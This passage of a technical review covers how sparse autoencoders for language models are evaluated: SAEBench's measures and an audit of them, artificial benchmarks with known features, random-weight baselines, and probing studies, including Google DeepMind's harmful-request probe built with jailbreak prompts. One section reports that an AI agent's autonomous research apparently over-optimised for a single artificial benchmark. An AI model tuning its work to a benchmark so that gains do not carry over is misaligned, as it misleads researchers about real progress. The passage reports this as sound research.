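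The measures agreed moderately with one another on the four very different autoencoders (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on the four similar ones (0.08). SAEBench can therefore distinguish very different designs but could easily miss a small improvement to an existing one.

#### Checking against known features

The last test used artificial activations with a known list of features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true feature directions. He then built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP and checked whether they ranked the autoencoders in the same order as this direct measurement. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

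| Measure | Few latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 0.70 (one latent) | not tested | not tested |
| SCR | 0.65 (ten latents) | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 (ten latents) | 0.46 | 0.60 |

No setting of TPP passes both this test and the previous one. With ten latents removed, the score rises during training but is unrelated to true quality. With 500 removed, it tracks quality on the artificial data but falls as real autoencoders train.

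SCR does better than the advice to abandon it suggests. With ten latents removed, it ranked the trained autoencoders almost as accurately as single-latent probing did, and the correlation was still positive with 20. But when Chanin scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders beat it on SCR. Improving a dictionary's SCR score could therefore move it away from the correct solution. The correlation also depended on the data. It was 0.90 when the features varied more in strength and −0.10 when they fired more often, though each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders.

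### Gaps in the measures that passed

Chanin considers the 113-task version of probing the most reliable measure of quality. It has little noise and separated the four different autoencoders better than any other measure except reconstruction. But it tests only the encoder. In one check, he shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope autoencoder so that each latent was paired with another latent's output direction. Scores for both kinds of probing and for automated interpretability barely changed, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

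Editing a model requires correct decoder directions, and of the measures Chanin recommends besides reconstruction, only RAVEL tests them. RAVEL itself has not been checked against known features, because it needs a real language model. Probing also stops distinguishing between dictionaries once they are good. On the artificial data, probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained autoencoder, although the match between the autoencoders' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

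Another weakness of automated interpretability is that it gives every sampled latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders, including SAEBench's. The ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. In some autoencoders, the latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 will usually include few or none of these, so the average score can be high even when the latents that matter most to an explanation are hard to interpret.

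### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

Two of Matryoshka's five leads are on SCR and TPP. The TPP lead is almost no evidence of a real advantage, because the measure is too noisy at the setting Karvonen and colleagues used. The 30–40% margin on SCR is well above the noise, so that lead is probably real, but a higher SCR score may not mean a better dictionary.

Matryoshka's lead in sparse probing was small. Karvonen and colleagues used the 35-task version, where a single comparison can't resolve differences below about 0.035. A consistent lead across several L0 values would be stronger evidence, but whether Matryoshka has one depends on the range of L0, since ReLU did best at high values.

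RAVEL is better evidence. Its scores hardly change when someone repeats the evaluation, but they do change when the decoder is damaged, and they improve with training. Retraining the autoencoder adds more noise than repeating the evaluation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders from five random starts and, in one setting, found a standard deviation of 0.009 on RAVEL, compared with 0.001 in Chanin's repeated evaluations. A lead based on single training runs therefore has to be larger than Chanin's table suggests before it counts as evidence of a better design. RAVEL also covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

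The largest advantage is on absorption, a measure that nobody has audited in the same way. The score has a clear rationale, and Bussmann and colleagues reported a tenfold difference from BatchTopK, which is too large to be explained by the kind of noise Chanin measured on the other tests. But this result covers only the first letters of words in one model, and Dalili and Mahdavi's results on GPT-2 small give reason to doubt that it holds for other concepts and models.

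On this evidence, in wide dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka greatly reduces absorption in spelling and probably makes edits to single facts more precise. Its lead on five of the eight measures does not support a broader claim.

The audit also weakens the evidence from C2R's good results on the two erasure tests, and from the changes in those scores after Karvonen's short end-to-end finetune. In the balanced Matryoshka study, the two tests favoured different weights for the inner levels. If both tests are unreliable, hedging may not be needed to explain why they disagreed. But without them, SAEBench has no dependable test of hedging, apart from whatever RAVEL picks up indirectly.

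Karvonen and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the audit, and researchers haven't settled on which measures to use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses SCR and TPP, as do Ghosh and colleagues. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* instead reports the 113-task probing scores and RAVEL over its five random starts.

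## Tests with known features and with random baselines

SAEBench's measures are indirect, but in tests on artificial activations researchers choose the features, so they can check directly how many an autoencoder recovers. Two groups have tested the newer designs this way and reached nearly opposite rankings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka recovers features best, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found it among the worst. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures.

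### An artificial model with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to be closer to a language model than the toy models of their earlier studies, which had 50 features or fewer. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. A generator produces each artificial activation by selecting which features are present, giving each a strength and adding up their directions.

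About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a child feature can appear only with its parent, and siblings never appear together. The features are also weakly correlated across trees. Individual features appear on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, and an input contains 34 features on average. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

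The autoencoders deliberately have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models are presumably too narrow as well. The test therefore includes hedging.

Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the decoder directions are right. A matching algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize total similarity, and the MCC is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It is calculated for each latent as a detector of the feature it most resembles, then averaged over latents.

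Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. They did not test plain TopK. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. Matryoshka still scored best when the researchers changed the correlations, the firing rates or the depth of the trees. But when each feature's strength varied a great deal, the old L1 design had the best MCC.

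These results agree with SAEBench, where Matryoshka also did well on many measures despite mediocre reconstruction. But a benchmark with so many parent–child pairs favors a design built to handle them, and nobody knows what share of a language model's features are related this way.

Even Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.974. The comparison favours the probes slightly, because the researchers tuned a separate threshold for each one. Still, the probes show that a linear readout can recover the information from the activations. This rules out one explanation researchers sometimes give for autoencoder failures, that language models may not store concepts as directions, as the reason here.

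### Matching Pursuit: better reconstruction, worse features

Matching Pursuit, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, has no separate encoder. It chooses its active latents one at a time. Starting with the activation itself as the remainder *r*, it repeats two steps *k* times:

1. Find the latent *i* whose decoder direction dᵢ has the largest dᵢ·r.
2. Add dᵢ·r to that latent's activation and replace *r* with r − (dᵢ·r)dᵢ.

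Matching Pursuit handles overlapping directions better than an ordinary encoder does. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input contains only the first latent's feature, at strength 1. An encoder that projects the input onto each direction gets 1 and 0.6, so with *k* = 2 both latents fire. Matching Pursuit picks the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the second latent doesn't fire.

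On *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit reconstructed best of all five designs but had poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell.

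This probably happens because, after a few steps, the remainder is mostly small errors and features the dictionary lacks. Matching Pursuit then picks the latent whose direction is closest to this remainder, whether or not that latent's feature is present. The more the latents' directions overlap, the easier it is to find one that fits. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve the frontier by making latents fire when their features are absent.

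### Dead latents by design

Matching Pursuit never had dead latents on this benchmark, and the ReLU autoencoders had none as long as the L1 penalty increased gradually at the start of training. JumpReLU had few, with settings tuned for the artificial data. BatchTopK had some dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, and Matryoshka had the most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think dead latents, rather than the nested design itself, explain why Matryoshka's scores drop at low L0.

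The ordinary auxiliary loss works poorly for Matryoshka autoencoders. If one of the first 128 latents is dead, it should learn something general that the other 127 miss. But the auxiliary loss trains it to predict the error left by all 4,096 latents together, which is much smaller and contains little that is general.

The per-prefix version gives each block of latents its own target. For the block that ends at latent *m*, it adds

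s × ‖(a − â(m)) − r̂(m)‖²

where â(m) is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and r̂(m) is the dead latents' prediction of the error, using only dead latents from that block. The factor *s* shrinks the term when few latents in the block are dead. This improved Matryoshka's scores and reduced its dead latents, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

### How much of the gap can training close?

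Chanin later had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly propose autoencoder improvements and test them on the benchmark, with occasional hints (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, 2026). The resulting changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about level with the supervised probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

Several changes contributed. Training started with a higher *k* and lowered it gradually. The autoencoder sorted its latents by firing frequency before applying the nested loss, so that a common concept learned late didn't have to move to an earlier latent. The agent also adapted an encoder from a 2010 paper. This encoder encodes the input, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the input and encodes what is left. It then adds 0.3 times the result to the original readings and selects the active latents again. Making this correction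 once worked best. With more than three corrections, reconstruction improved but recovery got worse, much as with Matching Pursuit.

Hedging probably causes most of the remaining error in MCC. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, so that every latent fired perfectly, MCC reached only about 0.87. The hedging formula from the background section shows how this can happen. Suppose a parent feature has a latent, its four children have none, and each child appears on a quarter of the parent's inputs. Squared error is lowest when the parent latent's decoder direction includes a quarter of each child's direction. If all five feature directions are perpendicular and the features are equally strong, the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the true parent direction is 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.25²), or about 0.89.

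Latents in a narrow dictionary can apparently fire at nearly the right times and still write impure directions. This surprised Chanin, who had expected hedging to spoil the firing too. If this also holds in language models, latents could be better for detecting concepts than for changing them.

So far there is little evidence that it does. At a strength of 0.3, the correction step seems to break autoencoders on language models, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise on SAEBench. He suspects that the agent over-optimised for this one artificial model.

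### A study that ranks TopK first

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler but more crowded data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. Their autoencoders had 3,200 latents, one per feature, and an L0 of 20, which matched the average number of features active at once. This setup removed the usual causes of absorption and hedging, which are hierarchy, correlation and a shortage of latents.

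In the easier version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. They mostly found the most common features. A dictionary containing exactly the most common 43% would include every feature present on at least one input in about 1,100, while one containing the most common 8% would include only those present on roughly 3% of inputs or more.

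Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents per input, which limits the alternative solutions that training can find. They then ran the same designs on *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK again came first. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary.

| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
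|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, behind JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found it to be the best of their five designs. TopK's lead doesn't contradict their results, because they didn't test it.

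### What could explain the conflict

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues, own data | Korznikov and colleagues, SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Relations between features | hierarchy and correlation | independent | hierarchy and correlation |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | not stated |
| L0 (true value) | 15–45 (34) | 20 (20) | 20 and 100 (34) |
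| Direction score | one-to-one matches | closest latent for each feature | closest match, averaged |
| Training inputs | 200 million | not stated | not stated |
| Auxiliary loss | yes for BatchTopK, per-prefix for Matryoshka | not stated | not stated |

Part of the difference comes from the data. Matryoshka's nested loss reduces accuracy and brings no benefit if the features have no hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues' data also have far more interference, relative to feature strength, than SynthSAEBench. A typical activation in their data has a length of about 4.8, so its component along an unrelated direction is typically about 4.8/√100, or 0.48, while a feature that is present has a strength of about 1. By this estimate, more than 50 absent features would give a reading above 1 on an average input, which contains only 20 features. On SynthSAEBench, typical interference is about 1 and features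 have strengths of 4 to 5, so such false readings are rare.

But heavy interference doesn't explain why TopK succeeded on the same data, and the choice of data can't explain the conflicting results on SynthSAEBench itself.

The studies also calculate their direction scores differently, but this doesn't resolve the conflict. If Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all 16,384 features, as in their own study, then with 4,096 latents each latent would have to cover four nearly perpendicular features, and the average similarity could not be much above 0.5. TopK scored 0.825, so its dictionary must have been wider or the average must have been over something else. If they averaged over latents, their score can't be lower than MCC for the same dictionary, because each latent is matched to its most similar feature without restriction. Matryoshka's 0.31 would then be even further from the 0.78 that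 Chanin reports. Either way, the dictionaries must be very different.

Dead latents could be one reason, particularly if Korznikov and colleagues trained Matryoshka without the per-prefix loss. But on SynthSAEBench dead latents were mainly a problem at an L0 of 15, and Matryoshka was still last at *k* = 100.

Short training is a more promising explanation. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but TopK decoders trained from different random seeds kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a similar pattern when compute is limited. Reconstruction appears finished, but the decoders agree hardly more than random ones would. Both studies measured agreement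 between dictionaries rather than recovery of true features. Still, an autoencoder trained too briefly could resemble the failed ones here, with good reconstruction and poor directions.

The reconstruction scores also suggest that Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoders hadn't trained to a good solution. At *k* = 20 on SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK explained ten percentage points less variance than TopK, a large deficit for a method that had reconstructed better than TopK in Bussmann and colleagues' tests on language models. Matryoshka is usually built on BatchTopK, so it could have had the same problem.

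It is still unclear why TopK avoided the problem and whether it would also beat a well-trained Matryoshka autoencoder. Training plain TopK with 4,096 latents on 200 million inputs would largely answer these questions, and an autoencoder of that size trains in about 20 minutes on one modern GPU.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much a score depends on what the autoencoder has learned. They trained three handicapped versions of each design:

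- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual measures detect learned features, a fully trained autoencoder should score far higher than the baselines. The group tested layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B with 131,072, using 500 million training tokens. In the best-known results, for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, the best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing with one latent, and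 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL.

These pairs compare full training with the best baseline on each measure, so the baseline sometimes differs between pairs. Averaged over three seeds, no baseline matches full training on every measure.

| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
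| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, which covered both models and several versions of the baselines. They were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. Each setting had only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good.

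#### What the close scores say about the measures

The clearest case is single-latent probing, which picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. In a dictionary that large, some latents will match a concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe on one entry of the raw activation scores 0.65, so an ordinary autoencoder improves the score by about 0.07. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder still achieves more than half of that improvement. Full training scores 0.03 higher than the frozen decoder, which is less than the 0.035 difference that Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison of single scores.

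Automated interpretability has a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, autoencoders for these random models scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as autoencoders for trained models. A latent can evidently respond to a set of texts that can be described, even if the model has learned nothing about them.

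The evidence from editing is weaker than it appears from the headline. On RAVEL, the editing test, an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it gets almost no credit for changing the target fact but almost full credit for leaving others alone. On Llama, one frozen-decoder autoencoder scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance. The fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Llama and at layer 19 of Gemma, so RAVEL hardly measures anything at these two sites, and near-equal scores there mean little. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the test does work, the random decoder did much worse than full training.

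The fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder's RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, far more than expected from Chanin's audit. This further weakens the evidence for Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL in SAEBench.

#### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline that matched full training on editing, and it isn't very random. If a direction of length one keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the part perpendicular to that starting point has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training can change where that part points. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. On SynthSAEBench, the fully trained autoencoders in Chanin's audit matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.56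 to 0.79.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen latent could point exactly at a given feature. This rules out perfect latents, but not latents that have learned a good part of a feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.68, but the single-latent probing score fell to 0.64, about the same as for a raw activation entry.

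They chose this baseline because, after 5% of ordinary training, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance (compared with 86% at the end), although most decoder directions had barely moved. They suspect that autoencoders get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed it.

#### What the close scores don't say about the features

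The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its abstract that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the current version, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves. The baselines support this narrower claim much better, since two dictionaries can get the same score on a weak test and still differ greatly in quality.

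Frozen TopK autoencoders also came close to fully trained ones on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. But if these measures can't distinguish learned features from random ones, they can't show that the advantage has disappeared.

Researchers working to improve autoencoders mostly accept the criticism of the measures but reject the pessimistic conclusion. Chanin cites the frozen baselines as one of several benchmarking failures and argues for better benchmarks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think better designs and training can solve the problem of poor recovery on artificial data. Chanin's later improvements support this view for one artificial model, but nobody has shown anything comparable for a language model.

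Korznikov and colleagues recommend that developers train all three baselines on the same data as any new design and compare the scores on each measure. They did not do this for Matryoshka on real activations, and their measures did not include absorption, so the strongest evidence for Matryoshka has not yet been checked against these baselines.

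## Probing: finding concepts with autoencoder latents

A linear probe predicts a property of a text by learning one weight for every entry of the activation, or 2,304 weights for Gemma 2 2B. A sparse probe, like those in SAEBench, uses only *k* latents, usually the ones whose activity differs most between texts with and without the property.

With plenty of correctly labelled examples, the linear probe should be hard to outperform, because the autoencoder discards part of the activation. Latents are more likely to help when the data are poor. With 20 examples, many settings of the probe's 2,304 weights fit perfectly, and most fail on new texts. If some labels are wrong, a flexible probe can fit the errors. A linear probe may also rely on a cue that no longer holds when the texts change in style or language. A classifier that can only combine a few clean concepts has fewer ways to make these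 mistakes.

### What unclean latents do to a probe

In the earlier absorption example, 30% of inputs start with S, but the "S" latent misses the 10% that are the word "short". A probe that uses this latent alone is right every time it fires, but it finds only 20 of every 30 cases, a recall of 67%. Adding the latent for "short" restores full recall. In real text, a letter can begin thousands of different words, so a probe with a handful of latents can still miss many of them.

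Hedging mainly harms precision. Suppose concept A is present on 20% of inputs, always at strength 1, and its latent also picks up 0.3 times the strength of another feature, B. B appears without A on 8% of inputs, half the time at strength 1, where the latent reads 0.3, and half the time at strength 4, where it reads 1.2. The latent reads 1 when A appears alone, so any cut-off that keeps every case of A also includes the 4% of inputs where B is strong and A is absent. Precision is then at most 20/24, or 83%.

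More latents won't repair this if the dictionary has none for B. A linear probe on the raw activation can still subtract B's direction. (If B never appears without A, the mixture causes no false alarms.)

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents help probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks range from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the JumpReLU autoencoders of Gemma Scope, and took the activation at the last token of each prompt. The score is AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

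The baselines were five classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression (the plain linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The autoencoder probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents.

With this many methods, picking the best test score on each dataset would reward luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead chose the method with the highest validation score and recorded its test score, as a user who can't see the test data would have to. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two test scores shows how much the autoencoder probes add to the user's existing tools. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

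With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule chose an autoencoder on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The four harder settings were meant to favour latents.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
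| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | worse than logistic regression on average |
| Shifted texts | eight datasets with, for example, translated prompts or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings, the validation data do not resemble the test data, so the group compared logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe.

The selection rule may hurt autoencoders. With very few examples, most methods have a perfect validation score, and the rule breaks such ties in favour of an autoencoder, even where a careful user might not. But logistic regression also had the higher average in every setting in a direct comparison. Repeating all the tests except those on shifted texts with Llama 3.1 8B and TopK autoencoders gave the same results.

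The "living room" task shows one way a latent can fail when the texts change. The best latent scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after they were translated into French. It fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations, and not at all on the French one. So it detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, although its automatic description doesn't mention a language. Dropping latents that a language model judged irrelevant helped a little on two of three tasks, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from the change in texts.

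#### A stronger baseline removes most of the wins

Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that latents slightly beat ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt, which can catch a cue that appears early. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of 60 datasets, autoencoder probes won on 19.6%, up from 2.2%.

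The original study also took the maximum of each raw activation entry for its baseline, which works poorly because single entries rarely represent anything. Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that learns which tokens to weight, similar to an attention head, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. With this sample size, the drop is about six datasets.

The next table gives five tasks from that experiment, chosen for this report to show the range. The autoencoder column gives the best test score among six versions (two sparsity levels, each with three ways of combining tokens), which favors autoencoders.

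| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best of six autoencoder probes | Attention-style probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Headline about Iran | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Moral judgement | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 |
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.867 |

On these tasks, latents are competitive when the concept is close to a word or a topic, but do worse when identifying it takes some reasoning.

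### Do newer designs probe better?

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs by release date, from the original ReLU autoencoder of October 2023 to Matryoshka in December 2024. They used SAEBench's autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with about 16,000 latents. They averaged the test scores of 16-latent probes over the datasets for each autoencoder, then kept the L0 with the best average for each design.

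The scores rose slightly with release date, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scatter was much larger than the rise. The harder settings showed at most a slight improvement. Over the same 14 months, reconstruction at a given sparsity clearly improved. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. They would like training losses that reward performance on real tasks, even if this somewhat worsens the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

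This is the most direct evidence on whether the new designs gave users better detectors, and it suggests that any gain is small. But it is a weak test of Matryoshka. A trend over eight dates counts every design as progress toward the same goal, when only Matryoshka targeted absorption. SAEBench had also warned that Matryoshka's advantages may shrink in dictionaries as narrow as these. And in a probe with 16 latents, the others can fill many of the gaps that absorption leaves in one, as the latent for "short" did above, so a real improvement in single latents could be hard to see.

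L0 and the number of latents used in the probe affect the score more clearly than the autoencoder's design does. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better probes in Gemma Scope, while width hardly mattered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise got poor probing results at low L0. In Chanin's audit, accuracy on the 113 datasets rose from 0.763 when probes used one latent to 0.800 when they used five, far more than the noise. This rise could come from splitting and absorption, which spread a concept over several latents, or from tasks that combine several concepts.

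#### A design from 2026

In the newest comparison, *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tests a matched filter autoencoder against TopK autoencoders from SAEBench and against Gemma Scope. The matched filter autoencoder passes the activation through a learned linear map, then uses the same unit-length direction to detect a latent and to write it. A latent therefore enters the top *k* only because the mapped activation has a large component along its direction, not because its encoder weights are large or its bias is high. The team trained it on about 29 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations.

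The new design beat both on SAEBench's own probing tasks. On the 113 datasets, its gains were marginal and the trends more variable, as Noroozi and colleagues describe them. Their results don't support their claim that improved autoencoders, including theirs, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. The new design also beat raw activations on SAEBench, but that comparison is meant for probes limited to a few inputs, and beating a few raw entries is much easier than beating a linear probe that uses all of them.

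They also tried a method similar in spirit to end-to-end training. Before training the autoencoder, they removed the one-third of the activation's directions that had the least effect, on average, on the model's final layer. This improved probes on the raw activations. Probes on the autoencoder's latents improved slightly when they used very few latents and not at all when they used more.

No published design has matched a plain linear probe across the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* found a similar gap on artificial data. Small improvements would be hard to confirm because, as Chanin's audit found, variants of one design are hard to tell apart using the 113 datasets.

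### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a single task directly relevant to safety. A probe had to recognise prompts where the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. Seven of the eight authors had helped develop the gated autoencoder, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

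They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) to harmful prompts and made other prompts harmless by changing the request, for example to counting the words in the text. The shifted test set came from different collections and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings absent from the training data. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted ones.

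The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had predicted that a few latents would carry over to new jailbreaks better than a linear probe.

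#### Attempts to repair the autoencoders

Gemma Scope's autoencoders had not been trained on a chat model's replies, so they may have lacked the relevant latents. The team therefore trained new autoencoders on chat data and finetuned existing ones. Both helped, and finetuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Further variations, such as reinitialising some latents before finetuning or adding the probe's prompts to the training data, made no clear difference.

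Part of the remaining gap comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction, not the choice of latents. A linear probe trained on the full reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the shifted set than a probe on the original activation, and 0.039 lower after finetuning. On prompts like those in training, the difference was only about 0.002. The reconstruction evidently drops information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so a linear classifier on the latents' contributions could not recover all of it, whichever latents were selected.

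Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect a mixture. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. The latents for the concepts involved may be unclean, or some may be missing from the dictionary. Finally, latents represent misleading cues as readily as real ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents doesn't steer it toward the real ones. Better designs could fix unclean or missing latents, but not the other two problems.

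#### The decision to give the work lower priority

The team decided to put less effort into fundamental autoencoder research and to explore other directions, including model diffing and models deliberately trained to deceive. They say the probing result alone wouldn't have justified this. The decision also rested on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, negative results on steering and unlearning, and known faults such as absorption. The team had seen few successes against strong baselines, and those were mostly in narrow settings. They speculate that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, but they don't call them useless, and Google DeepMind later released *Gemma Scope 2*.

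The experiment covers one concept in one model, with JumpReLU autoencoders, so it doesn't show how Matryoshka autoencoders would do. Smith and colleagues single out the Matryoshka design as an encouraging sign and recommend that future work focus on such faults rather than on the frontier.

### Finding faults in the data

Both groups found latents useful for inspecting datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent task, one of the best latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting questions rather than harm. The team might have missed this without the autoencoder. They removed this and similar cues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

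Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent for punctuation separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. On three news-topic datasets, one latent scored about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length. Such shortcuts also make the 113 datasets a weaker test, because a probe can score well by using them.

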